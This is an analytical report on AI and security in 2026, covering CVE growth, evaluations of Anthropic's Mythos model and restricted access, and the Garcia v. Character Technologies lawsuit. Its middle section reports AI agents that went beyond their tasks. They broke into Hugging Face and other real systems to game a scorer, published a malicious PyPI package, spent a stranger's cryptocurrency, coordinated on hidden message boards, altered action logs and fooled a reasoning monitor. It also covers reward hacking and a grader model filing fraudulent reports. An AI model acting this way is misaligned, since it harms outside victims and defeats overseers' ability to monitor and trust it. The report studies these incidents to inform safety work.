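Garrity attributed 442 CVEs to Anthropic, or about 0.5% of those published in 2026. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 by 13 November and that another tracker, CVE.ICU, had counted 97,664 by the next morning. CVE.ICU counted 48,150 in all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck said that people using AI to search for flaws accounted for "a majority" of the flood.

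Part of the rise comes from record-keeping. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) notes that two organisations, including VulnCheck, had added old flaws to the catalogue. It also notes that the amount of software keeps growing. Its forecast of about 66,000 CVEs for 2026 now looks low.

VulnCheck estimates that attackers exploit about 1.4% of published flaws. If that share had applied in both years, attackers would have exploited about 670 of the flaws from 2025 and about 1,400 of those from 2026, because the number of exploited flaws rises with the total even when the percentage stays the same.

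That calculation assumes a constant share, but the share is falling in VulnCheck's own data. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) counts 495 flaws for which evidence of exploitation first appeared in the first half of the year, a share of 1.4%, down from 1.9% a year before. The Next Web reported that the number of exploited flaws had grown by 10% over the previous six months, while the number of published flaws grew by 45%. If the second half of 2026 matches the first, the year will end with about 990 newly exploited flaws, well short of 1,400.

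Google's narrower count rose faster. Its analysts found 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited between January and August, against 127 in all of 2025, or about two-thirds more per month. Neither count shows that exploitation doubled, as the number of published flaws did.

The percentage is unreliable. A flaw published in 2019 and first exploited in 2026 can count among 2026's exploited flaws but not its published ones. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of software flaws, does not divide one count by the other, partly because more organisations can now issue CVE numbers, which adds to the published total without giving attackers anything new. Flaws published in November have also had little time to be exploited.

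None of these figures measures harm directly. An exploited flaw counts once whether attackers use it against one company or ten thousand. The published total also includes flaws that defenders found and fixed before any attacker knew of them, so some of the increase is good news. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI, or 1.3%, close to the rate for flaws in general. The clearest effect of the doubling so far is more work for the people who decide which patches matter.

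### Epoch AI's review

The flood could have many causes, so it is weak evidence about Mythos in particular. Two days after Fable 5 went on sale, Epoch AI published a review of whether the model was a major advance. Epoch assessed finding flaws and exploiting them separately.

Epoch combined about fifteen tests into one index of exploitation ability. Most of the tests measure how well a model can build a working attack. In one, ExploitBench, models get descriptions of 41 real flaws in the engine that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome, and earn points for each level of control they gain, up to being able to run any code. On the combined index, Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months.

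Sceptics had pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos on many tests and that its launch caused no catastrophe. Epoch found that the models appeared tied because some testers had used an early version of Mythos, weaker than the one Glasswing partners received, and because several tests were too easy for both models to show a difference. On the combined index, GPT-5.5 was only two to three months ahead of trend.

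In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the UK government's AI Security Institute reports that its own tests showed a significant improvement in simulated attacks with many steps. Quinn, writing for the news site DIGIT, says the institute could not establish whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. Epoch notes that Mythos later completed the whole attack on one of the institute's simulated networks in three of ten attempts, and that no other model had completed it before.

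Epoch was much less sure about finding flaws, because no test was hard enough to separate the best models. It looked instead at 21 organisations, whose published serious flaws exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. The increase looks like the effect of a new model, but it also coincided with up to $100 million of free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with equal spending on searches.

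Firefox shows how hard it is to separate the effect of a better model from that of better tools. Anthropic's *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, found 22 flaws in the browser in two weeks. Mozilla later fixed 271 with Mythos, more than ten times as many. But Help Net Security reports that Mozilla's engineers had by then built new software to direct the search, and that the effort used Opus 4.6 as well as Mythos. The better model probably helped, though nobody can say how much of the increase it explains.

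Other evidence suggests that earlier models were already good at finding software flaws. The startup AISLE reported that some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a flaw may be easier than searching a whole program for it. When curl's maintainers first tried Mythos in the spring, one of its five findings was a real vulnerability, and it was minor. They had already used several other AI tools, which may have left little to find.

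Epoch concluded that the main gain in finding flaws was probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious. The maintainers' severity ratings, which came out later, cast some doubt on the gain in judgement. Mythos may well rate severity more accurately than older models did, but Claude's ratings were still much too high.

### Restricted access as a safeguard

Staged release means giving a dangerous model to defenders before everyone else. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), from the policy institute IAPS, calls Glasswing a differential access programme and urges policymakers to treat AI's growing hacking abilities as a national security risk. The argument for restricting access depends on how much defenders can repair before attackers get a similar model.

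Anthropic announced Mythos Preview nine weeks before Fable 5 went on sale, and some partners had started work several weeks before the announcement. Nine weeks is less than the 90 days that maintainers conventionally get to fix a single flaw. Less than three weeks before the sale, maintainers had patched only about one in seven of the serious open-source flaws Anthropic had reported. The head start probably helped companies such as Mozilla, which could fix their own code at once, more than projects that had to wait for a volunteer. Fable 5's safeguards therefore had to prevent users from exploiting the flaws that were still unpatched.

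It is hard to tell whether the restriction prevented any attacks. Garrity found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 CVEs attributed to Anthropic, and argued that the danger had been exaggerated. But Anthropic had reported these flaws to the people who could fix them, so there would also be few attacks if the programme had worked. Attacks using a model as capable as Mythos, without safeguards, would be a better test, but those Anthropic described in September involved only its weaker models. Epoch expects that wide access to such abilities would force everyone to patch much faster or face many more successful break-ins.

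In October Anthropic began letting security professionals apply for one of three levels of access to its strongest models, with fewer automatic blocks than other customers face. Glasswing's members will move to a level called Specialized Access. Vetting applicants is a stronger check than accepting a user's claim to be a security tester, but it would not stop someone who steals an approved customer's access keys, as the French-speaking activist did with ordinary ones.

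## AI agents that broke into real systems without being told to

In 2026 several AI developers disclosed that, during testing, their agents had gone beyond their assigned tasks and broken into real organisations' systems. Nobody had ordered these break-ins, whereas the spies and extortionists who misused Claude had chosen their victims.

Many of the tasks were capture-the-flag exercises, a common form of security training. The organisers hide secret text, called the flag, on a computer, and the player has to break in and retrieve it. Developers use these exercises to test how well a new model can hack. They usually switch off the safeguards in customers' versions, because they learn little about a model's skill if it refuses to hack.

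### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, the agent must exploit a given software flaw to get a flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models had never solved 198 of the tasks. Some of these are probably impossible, because not every flaw can be turned into a working attack.

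OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another, but on 8 July one of them found a way to leave messages that others could read. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used this message board over the next five days, including the roughly 700 that attacked Hugging Face. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93% were among the 198 unsolved ones.

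The agents didn't need the attack even to cheat. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flags without hacking anything. But some had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the automatic scorer would also check how they got the flag, though OpenAI's version did not. They started looking for ways to fool it, and METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked.

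The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained login details for the company's messaging system. They also got into accounts on four other public services, according to eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026). Other agents gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI said the incident did not affect its customers' data.

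Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did, and announced on 16 July that it suspected an AI agent. Hugging Face did not learn whose agent it was until the following week, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company told Hugging Face and the public two days later. An internal OpenAI team had already seen agents leaving each other messages and using the internet without permission in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how serious this was.

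In September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had also used a neglected German programming wiki as a message board for about two months, making more than 15,000 edits. Anyone can edit the wiki, so this was not a break-in. The public learned of it from outside researchers rather than from OpenAI. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it had considered the case similar to ones it had already shared, and that the field had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

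### Four break-ins during Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic described what it found in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and in September added a fourth incident in a longer assessment of the models' behaviour. All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by an outside company, Irregular. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the test machines connected.

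- In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target, which made the task impossible. It tried to give up eight times, but the command for ending the task did not work. It then broke into another organisation's machine, changed the settings and read one person's private information.
- Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. After failing for most of the session, it found a real company with nearly the same name, downloaded its users' records and deleted an account. Four separate runs attacked this company.
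- Claude Mythos 5 had to break into another fictional company. It published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed, after at one point looking for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number it needed to register. Fifteen real systems installed the package. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security firms that scan new software, and Claude used login details from one of them to enter that firm's database.
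- An unreleased research model lost its target when the test machine shut down on schedule. It scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it recognised that the company was real.

The damage seems to have been modest. Anthropic considered the Opus 4.7 case the most serious in its effects, because the model reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. PyPI removed the malicious package within an hour. But neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by the end of July had noticed the intrusion. After finding the January case, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

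### Other incidents, and the delay in reporting them

OpenAI began publishing cases under a new disclosure framework in September. In *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, Forlini (2026) reports that the list had 19 cases by mid-October. Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. Some were not break-ins. In the most recent case, on 6 October, a model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to submit fraudulent reports of its findings.

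In one case on the list, an agent doing a research task downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had at first refused it access. Its written reasoning included repeated doubts about whether this was ethical. In another case, an agent found a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet and made a payment from it to complete a test, reasoning that the money was "effectively abandoned".

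An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the government did not learn of it until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

Other developers had similar problems. Meta reported an incident on 6 August that happened while it was testing an unreleased model, according to Gravestein, and CNN reported that the model had hacked another company. The next day the Chinese developer Moonshot AI reported that its Kimi K3 model had escaped a test environment built by the UK's AI Security Institute. In September Google confirmed that its Gemini models had entered real companies' systems during tests. The Indian Express reported that three companies were affected. METR has documented 44 cases of agents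 from major developers defying their users, escaping tests or faking results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

The table gives the delays for incidents with known dates.

| Incident | Happened | Developer found it | Developer made it public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | 10–13 July | 19–20 July | 21 July |
| Three Claude break-ins | From April | 24 July | 30 July |
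| Claude Opus 4.6 break-in | January | August | September |
| Payment from a stranger's wallet | 26 June | September | October |

Developers usually disclosed an incident within days or weeks of learning about it. Most of the delay came before they knew, because nobody was watching the agents closely enough. Meanwhile, a victim that had not noticed the intrusion had no reason to change its passwords. The organisation that Opus 4.6 broke into remained unaware for about seven months.

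### Misconfigured tests, recklessness and misalignment

Anthropic at first blamed the setup of the tests, and in July it called its incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, meaning a model acting in ways its developer did not intend. Claude had been told there was no internet, so it was arguably reasonable for it to treat real companies as part of the exercise. Anthropic still believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the machines had been properly isolated.

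But the configuration error explains only how Claude reached real companies, not why it kept attacking them when there were signs that they were real. It also doesn't explain the incidents elsewhere. OpenAI had tested its isolation, and the agents got through it using previously unknown flaws. In August the AI Security Institute reported that, in one of its tests, Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the model was intentionally given internet access in that case.

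By September Anthropic had changed its mind, largely because of experiments using records of the incidents. Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the PyPI incident separately, and the copies judged that 79% of it probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. It could tell the real internet from a simulation, but it interpreted the evidence in ways that let it continue, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning.

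Researchers also tested whether Mythos 5 would have acted differently if it had recognised that the internet was real. They restarted the run just before the model committed to its plan and added signs that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went outside the exercise about 45% of the time with or without the signs. It reliably abandoned its original route to PyPI only when a line of text stated outright that the machine was on the public internet. Anthropic describes this willingness to risk harm to complete a task as recklessness.

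Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It wrote that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission. In reruns with nothing changed, it acted against the company 69% of the time. This fell to 23% when a notice on the company's system said that access was not permitted, and to zero with an explicit prohibition from the operator. Clearer instructions might therefore have prevented that incident. They worked less well on Mythos 5, which stopped in 90% of reruns when it was reminded of the task's limits just before its next action, but in only 40% when the reminder came three steps earlier.

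The research model that stopped by itself may have done so by luck, although its behaviour seemed like good news in July. When Anthropic replayed the moment when the model recognised a real company, it backed off within ten steps only 5.5% of the time. When researchers gave the same model a permitted way to quit, it abandoned its task in every rerun, within four steps of losing its target. Along with the unsolved ExploitGym tasks, this is fairly strong evidence that agents become more dangerous when they have an impossible task and no way to stop.

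Training could explain why agents persist. Developers automatically reward models for succeeding at tasks, and a model that cheats without being caught also gets the reward. Such cheating is called reward hacking. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the testing system became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model behind the Hugging Face attack. Yoshua Bengio gave a similar explanation in an essay that Forlini quotes.

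Anthropic tested this explanation with a simplified simulation of the attack. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to reward-hack attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while none of eight ordinary Claude models did. This is better evidence of a cause than OpenAI's trend, but because the simulation had easy exploits, it is weak evidence of how often a real attack would happen.

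A product decision probably also contributed. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with exercises that rewarded it for accepting failure, and another without them. Employees found the second version more usable, so Anthropic released that one. The company now thinks removing the exercises was a mistake and probably made the model less aligned.

The three explanations are therefore compatible. Poor isolation gave some agents access to real systems, and misaligned behaviour, including recklessness, led them to attack. It is less clear how serious the misalignment was. Anthropic found no sign that Claude had goals beyond its assigned task, worked with other agents or tried to hide what it did. OpenAI's agents did work together, and METR found that they researched ways to alter the records of their actions. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained such alterations, all small.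 These agents were still trying to pass a test, but hiding evidence makes any misbehaviour harder to catch.

The agents also influenced one another. One wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure and paused, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others read the board, judged the attack unethical and refused to join.

Outsiders can check only part of this account. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the period under investigation and could remove non-public information from the report. METR says the removals did not affect its conclusions except where it noted otherwise. METR also had to rely on AI agents for much of the analysis, and it describes them as often unreliable. In a letter to OpenAI, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) questioned the limits on the investigation and suggested that the agents' activity was broader than the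 company had acknowledged.

### A present harm that also bears on loss of control

The break-ins make it hard to separate present risks from speculative ones. They have identifiable victims and, in principle, measurable costs, but people who fear losing control of AI also cite them as early evidence of that danger. These people used to rely on theory and laboratory studies, but they can now also point to real agents that ignored limits, coordinated without permission and attacked outsiders while their developers failed to notice.

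OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" and said current models could cause loss-of-control incidents. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, thought it might be the last such warning. Theo Bearman of the policy institute IAPS also called it a warning shot, in comments quoted by Common Dreams.

OECD's *OpenAI Cyber Incident Spurs US 'AI Kill Switch' Legislation* (2026) describes a bipartisan bill, proposed in response to the attack, that would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down or slow dangerous AI models. People who care only about present victims and people who care mainly about extinction could both support this power, though they would probably still disagree about slowing down AI development.

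The incidents are much weaker evidence that AI will cause extinction than that agents will break into more systems. They fall short of loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it, because OpenAI regained control once it understood what was happening, though this took more than one attempt. After OpenAI rebuilt the system that hosted the first message board, the agents made another. When the German wiki's moderators began deleting pages, an agent directed the others to a backup. To predict a catastrophe from these incidents, one has to assume that future agents will be much more capable and still behave this way, and that people will fail to contain them.

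Evidence on the second assumption is mixed. Bengio told Fortune (2026) that recent frontier models showed far higher rates of misalignment than earlier ones. In Anthropic's simulated capture-the-flag exercises, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, but the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. The newer models took such actions only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. The improvement is encouraging, but nobody knows how well it would carry over to the real internet.

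### The case for ordinary security remedies

Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos argues in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* that the Hugging Face attack was more about containment than about the attacker, and that the basic security practices of the past three decades still decide the outcome. On this view, companies should isolate their tests, monitor them, and tell victims promptly, none of which requires a theory of machine intentions.

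Much of the evidence supports him. Claude got into real companies' systems by basic means such as guessing weak passwords, which a human intruder could also have done. OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' reasoning but was not running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI also found that running a model with the instructions and software ChatGPT normally uses could make it over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in these tests.

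Some analysts doubted that the models had acted on their own. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* points out that neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's incidents would have happened without prompting, and the developers had told these agents to hack something. Anthropic also thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody asks Claude to carry out a cyberattack. But the OpenAI agent that took the hospital data was doing research at the time. In Anthropic's simulations of ordinary programming work, Mythos 5 tried to escape its test environment in 59% of runs, although Mythos 5.1 never did.

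Responsibility is also harder to assign than in an ordinary break-in. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, told KQED that if a foreign state had done the same thing, people would probably call it a crime and a dangerous act of cyber-espionage. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, The Record reported. Criminal hacking laws mostly address intruders who mean to break in. That is one reason for the proposals to make AI companies liable for such incidents and for the state lawsuits that cite them.

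McKerchar's remedies would probably have prevented most of these break-ins, but one of them, monitoring, may need changes to work on AI agents. An AI monitor that Anthropic tested on the record of the PyPI incident flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. It had accepted Mythos 5's written argument that the internet was simulated. When researchers showed the monitor only the actions and their results, without Mythos 5's reasoning, it flagged about half of the actions.

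## Garcia v. Character Technologies: is a chatbot a product?

The break-ins by AI agents mostly harmed organisations, but the lawsuit *Garcia v. Character Technologies* was about the death of one boy. Sewell Setzer III, of Orlando, Florida, died by suicide in February 2024, aged 14, after ten months of using Character.AI, an app for talking to chatbots that play characters. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google.

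Garcia relied heavily on product liability, so the court had to decide whether a chatbot app is a product. Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida gave a qualified yes in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), an order she signed on 20 May. The case settled before a jury heard any evidence.

### The allegations

Character.AI users message chatbots that play fictional people, celebrities or professionals. Users can also create a character by writing a name and description, though Garcia alleged that even these characters depend mostly on the company's programming and training data. The characters write "Uhm" and stammer when they are supposed to be nervous, and the app shows moving dots as if someone were typing. Until August 2024, the app was rated for ages 12 and over. According to Tech Policy Press' *Megan Garcia v. Character Technologies,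 Et Al*, Garcia claimed that the company knew its design was dangerous.

Setzer talked mainly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were romantic or sexual. He also talked to a character that presented itself as a licensed therapist. Garcia alleged that he became addicted within a couple of months. He wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without one of the characters, and he withdrew from his family and left his basketball team. His parents took him to a human therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. The therapist did not know about the app and blamed social media. Setzer was exchanging messages with a character shortly before he died.

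Both sides could have used the therapist's evidence at a trial. Garcia could have argued that the app was the cause everyone missed, while the defendants could have argued that the boy had an illness with other causes.

### What a motion to dismiss decides

The defendants filed motions to dismiss, which ask a judge to end a case before anyone has examined the evidence. The judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they support a plausible claim against the defendants. Conway's account of Setzer's life therefore came from Garcia's complaint, which the defendants had not yet had to rebut.

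A plaintiff who gets past this stage gains access to the defendants' documents and can question their employees under oath. The defendants can ask for judgment again after the evidence is gathered, and a jury then decides any claims that remain. A ruling by one federal trial judge does not bind other judges, although they may find it persuasive.

Even so, such rulings matter because they change what lawyers expect to win. In a sceptical post on his blog, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Eric Goldman predicted that the decision would encourage more lawsuits. He thought it might give plaintiffs false hope or help their lawyers to "overrun and extinguish the AI industry". Garcia's lawyer, Meetali Jain, called the decision historic.

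### The line between the app and its ideas

The defendants argued that Character.AI was a service, to which strict product liability does not apply. Florida's courts have never settled on a definition of "product". The legal guide they follow gives only physical examples, such as a car, a water heater and a chair. A later edition adds that electricity and other intangible things can count as products if people sell and use them much as they do physical goods.

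Courts have usually refused to treat ideas, words and images as products. One rejected a claim that a video game had inspired a player to stab the plaintiff's son, and another refused to extend strict liability to the text of *Dungeons & Dragons*. But if poison in a book's binding injured someone, the publisher could be liable for the binding as a product without being liable for the story.

Conway applied the same distinction to software. She relied partly on a Florida case in which someone hit by a Lyft driver claimed that the company's ride-hailing app had distracted the driver. The trial court held that the app was a product because the claim concerned a defect in the app, not an idea it conveyed. Conway ruled that Character.AI was also a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it.

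The Lyft case is an imperfect guide because a distracting app is dangerous regardless of what is in its messages, whereas Setzer was allegedly harmed by conversations that he read and believed. Conway also cited a case about the dating app Grindr, which was closer because it involved missing age checks. But the Grindr opinion was only a recommendation to a judge, and the parties ended the case before the judge adopted it.

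The missing age checks are the easiest to classify of the features Garcia complained about. Conway listed them among the app's design choices, and a jury could assess them without reading any conversations. A gambling app that admitted children would have the same flaw. Garcia would still have had to prove that this flaw contributed to her son's death, which might have been difficult because Setzer was 14 and the app was rated 12 and over. A check that enforced the rating would have let him in. An age check could have helped only if the company had also raised the minimum age or given teenagers a safer version.

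A character's claim to be human is harder to classify as design. The typing dots appear whatever the character writes, and Conway also counted the programmed human mannerisms as design. But "I am a real person" is a statement, and nobody would call a novel defective because a robot in it said the same thing. The better argument for treating the claim as design is that so many characters made it: Garcia alleged that many if not most of them insisted they were real when a user asked. If characters with different creators all give the same false answer, the cause is probably the underlying model. Conway used this allegation to let a separate claim of deceptive business practices proceed, but did not say whether the false answer was itself a product defect.

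Under Conway's ruling, Garcia could not base a product claim on a harmful sentence alone, such as one character telling Setzer not to "entertain the romantic or sexual interests of other women". But Garcia could sue over the lack of a filter that should have blocked such a sentence. Conway counted users' inability to exclude indecent content as an alleged design defect, and wrote that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects".

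That reasoning could make the distinction almost meaningless. Everything a chatbot writes depends on how it was built, so a lawyer can describe nearly any bad sentence as a missing safeguard. The distinction is easier to defend if a design claim requires evidence about the whole system, such as how often it sends sexual messages to users who say they are children and whether a safer version was feasible. The usual tests for a design defect require this kind of evidence. One shocking transcript wouldn't be enough, although it might lead investigators to a wider pattern.

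Garcia's criticism outside court was partly about design. In testimony to the US Senate, Garcia (2025) objected to chatbots with a memory that captures "a psychiatric profile of our kids". A memory feature is fairly clearly part of the app, but most of the harm it could do would again come through what the chatbot writes.

### Whether a chatbot's output is speech

The defendants also argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States, barred all of Garcia's claims. This defence went further than their argument that Character.AI was a service rather than a product, which would still have let her sue the company for negligence.

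The defendants argued that a chatbot's output is speech and that users have a right to receive it, not that the chatbot itself has rights. The Supreme Court has protected video games, whose characters also talk to players, and the defendants argued that Character.AI should be treated the same way. They also argued that if courts made companies pay whenever fiction had a terrible effect on someone, companies might stop offering it to everyone else.

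Garcia replied that the company could not assert its users' rights, and that the chatbot's output was not speech because nobody intended to express anything by it. Conway rejected the first argument because sellers can sometimes defend their customers' rights. She compared Character Technologies to a beer seller who had challenged a law that let young women, but not young men, buy weak beer.

On the second point, Conway said she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech at that stage. The defendants had listed things that resemble chatbots, but they had not explained why words that a language model strings together express anything. She left open whether they could explain it later.

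Conway drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about social media. If a company writes an algorithm to remove posts that support a certain view, the algorithm carries out a choice people at the company made. If the company instead asks an AI tool to remove whatever is "hateful", Barrett wondered whether any human has made an expressive choice. Conway thought Character.AI looked more like the second case. This is fairly thin support, since Barrett wrote only for herself and only posed the question.

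The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, called Conway's analysis "cursory" in its *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* and noted that the First Amendment had barred similar claims against other media for decades. Legal Newsline quoted FIRE's view that AI output deserves the same protection as expression "created with any other tool".

The comparison with a tool works well when a user invents a character, describes a scene and asks the model to write it, much as a novelist might use unusually capable software. It works less well when the company's model supplies a line the user did not ask for, because it is then unclear whose expression the line is.

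The defendants had a better argument based on readers' rights. People can learn from a text or enjoy it whether or not a human meant anything by it, so if the law protects readers for their own sake, the author's intentions should matter less. Conway accepted that users' rights were relevant but still looked for a human choice behind the output, and she did not fully reconcile the two. Garcia could respond that the cases on readers' rights all involved human authors.

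Even a ruling that chatbot output is speech would not have settled everything, because the First Amendment does not protect some kinds of speech, such as fraud. A claim about missing age checks would probably have had a better chance of surviving than a claim about a romantic message, because it depends less on what the chatbot says.

No appeals court reviewed the question. As FIRE explains, a defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal immediately after losing a motion to dismiss.

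### Google and the founders

Google said it did not make or distribute the app. Its spokesman said the two companies were "entirely separate", according to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit* (2025).

Garcia described a much closer relationship. Shazeer and De Freitas had developed the conversational model LaMDA at Google. Google refused to release it to the public, citing its safety policies. The two left in November 2021 and founded Character Technologies. In May 2023 Google began supplying the company with cloud computing in return for a loan that could convert into shares. In August 2024 Google agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license the company's model and rehire both founders.

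Conway allowed two theories of Google's liability to proceed. The first was that Google had supplied a defective component, like a company that sells faulty brakes to a carmaker. Google would not have been liable under this theory merely because Character Technologies used technology similar to what Google had published. But Garcia alleged that the model began at Google, and that Google contributed intellectual property and took a substantial part in building the model into the app.

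The second theory was that Google had knowingly helped Character Technologies do wrong. Google's researchers had warned that users might read too much meaning into a chatbot's words, and Conway thought one could infer from the allegations that Google actually knew the app was defective. Garcia would have needed stronger evidence at trial, because the warnings were about Google's own models. Google could have known that this type of technology can mislead people without knowing that another company's app was defective.

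The claim over Google's cloud services had implications for other suppliers, since many AI companies rent the computing power they need to operate. The Supreme Court had already refused to hold Twitter liable for terrorists' use of a service that was open to everyone. Conway distinguished that case because Google had allegedly adapted its services to Character Technologies' needs. If she had accepted ordinary cloud computing as enough to support the claim, any supplier that knew of a customer's defective product might have been at risk of liability.

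The founders also argued that a Florida court had no power over them personally. Garcia answered that they had controlled the company so completely that it was not really separate from them. Conway gave her time to gather evidence and let the founders raise the objection again. One of them did so in August 2025, and Garcia was still opposing his effort to leave the case that December, according to Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*.

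### What happened to each claim

Conway dismissed only one of the claims the defendants had challenged. She also removed Google's parent company, Alphabet, from the case, at Garcia's own request.

| Claim | Defendants' objection | Conway's ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Strict product liability | The app is a service | Proceeds for defects in the app |
| Negligence | They had no special relationship with Setzer, so owed him no duty of care | Proceeds, because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk |
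| Breach of a Florida law on sexual conduct towards children online | The messages did not simulate sexual activity | Proceeds |
| Failure to warn | Garcia had not shown that she monitored her son's technology or read warnings | Proceeds |
| Deceptive business practices | The alleged deception did not harm Setzer | Proceeds, because he allegedly believed the characters were real |
| Unjust enrichment | Setzer got the app's paid features in return for his money | Proceeds |
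| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | The conduct was not outrageous, and was not aimed at Garcia | Dismissed for good |

Some of the surviving claims were stronger than others. The claim under the law on sexual conduct survived partly because both sides had offered only bare assertions about whether the messages broke that law. On the failure-to-warn claim, Conway found no legal authority that required a parent to describe a history of obeying warnings. Garcia had said she would have kept her son off the app if she had known its dangers, but at trial the defendants could have questioned whether a warning would have changed anything.

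The dismissed claim failed because of rules that have little to do with AI. In Florida, "outrageous" conduct typically has to include offensive physical contact, which a chatbot cannot make. The plaintiff must also be the target of the conduct, or be present when it harms a close relative. Garcia had not known about the conversations. The dismissal is therefore almost no evidence about whether the app was safe.

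### Settlement and bankruptcy

On 7 January 2026 a court filing showed that Garcia had agreed to settle with Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. KEYT reported that the defendants had also settled four other cases, in New York, Colorado and Texas, and that the terms were not available.

In a statement published by Legal Newsline, the families' lawyers called the agreement a "comprehensive settlement in principle", meaning that the parties had agreed on the essentials but still had to complete it. They also praised the company for "innovative and decisive steps" on teenagers' safety. Their praise is weak evidence that the app had become safe, because they had just agreed to end their lawsuits against the company.

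The court dismissed Garcia's case that month but gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Law360 reported that in February an Orlando law firm was claiming a share of the fees from the settlement, which was still pending. The final dismissals came in October, according to Moen's *ai chatbot lawsuits* (2026), a review of court records published by an app maker.

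No court decided whether Character.AI was defective or whether it caused Setzer's death. Companies settle weak claims as well as strong ones to avoid legal costs, bad publicity or the risk of a large verdict. Moen found that, as of 25 October 2026, no court had held any chatbot company liable for a death or an injury.

By then Character Technologies was bankrupt. According to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), it filed on 12 October under Chapter 11 of American bankruptcy law, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells itself. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and said it would close the app if no buyer would keep it running.

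Lawsuits were only one of the causes the company gave for its bankruptcy. In a filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), it listed its high costs first, then "potential litigation related liabilities" and dealings with regulators. It had also lost both founders and dozens of other employees to Google in 2024. Investors had valued it at more than $1 billion in March 2023, when it had no revenue, according to Harrison Dupré's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026).

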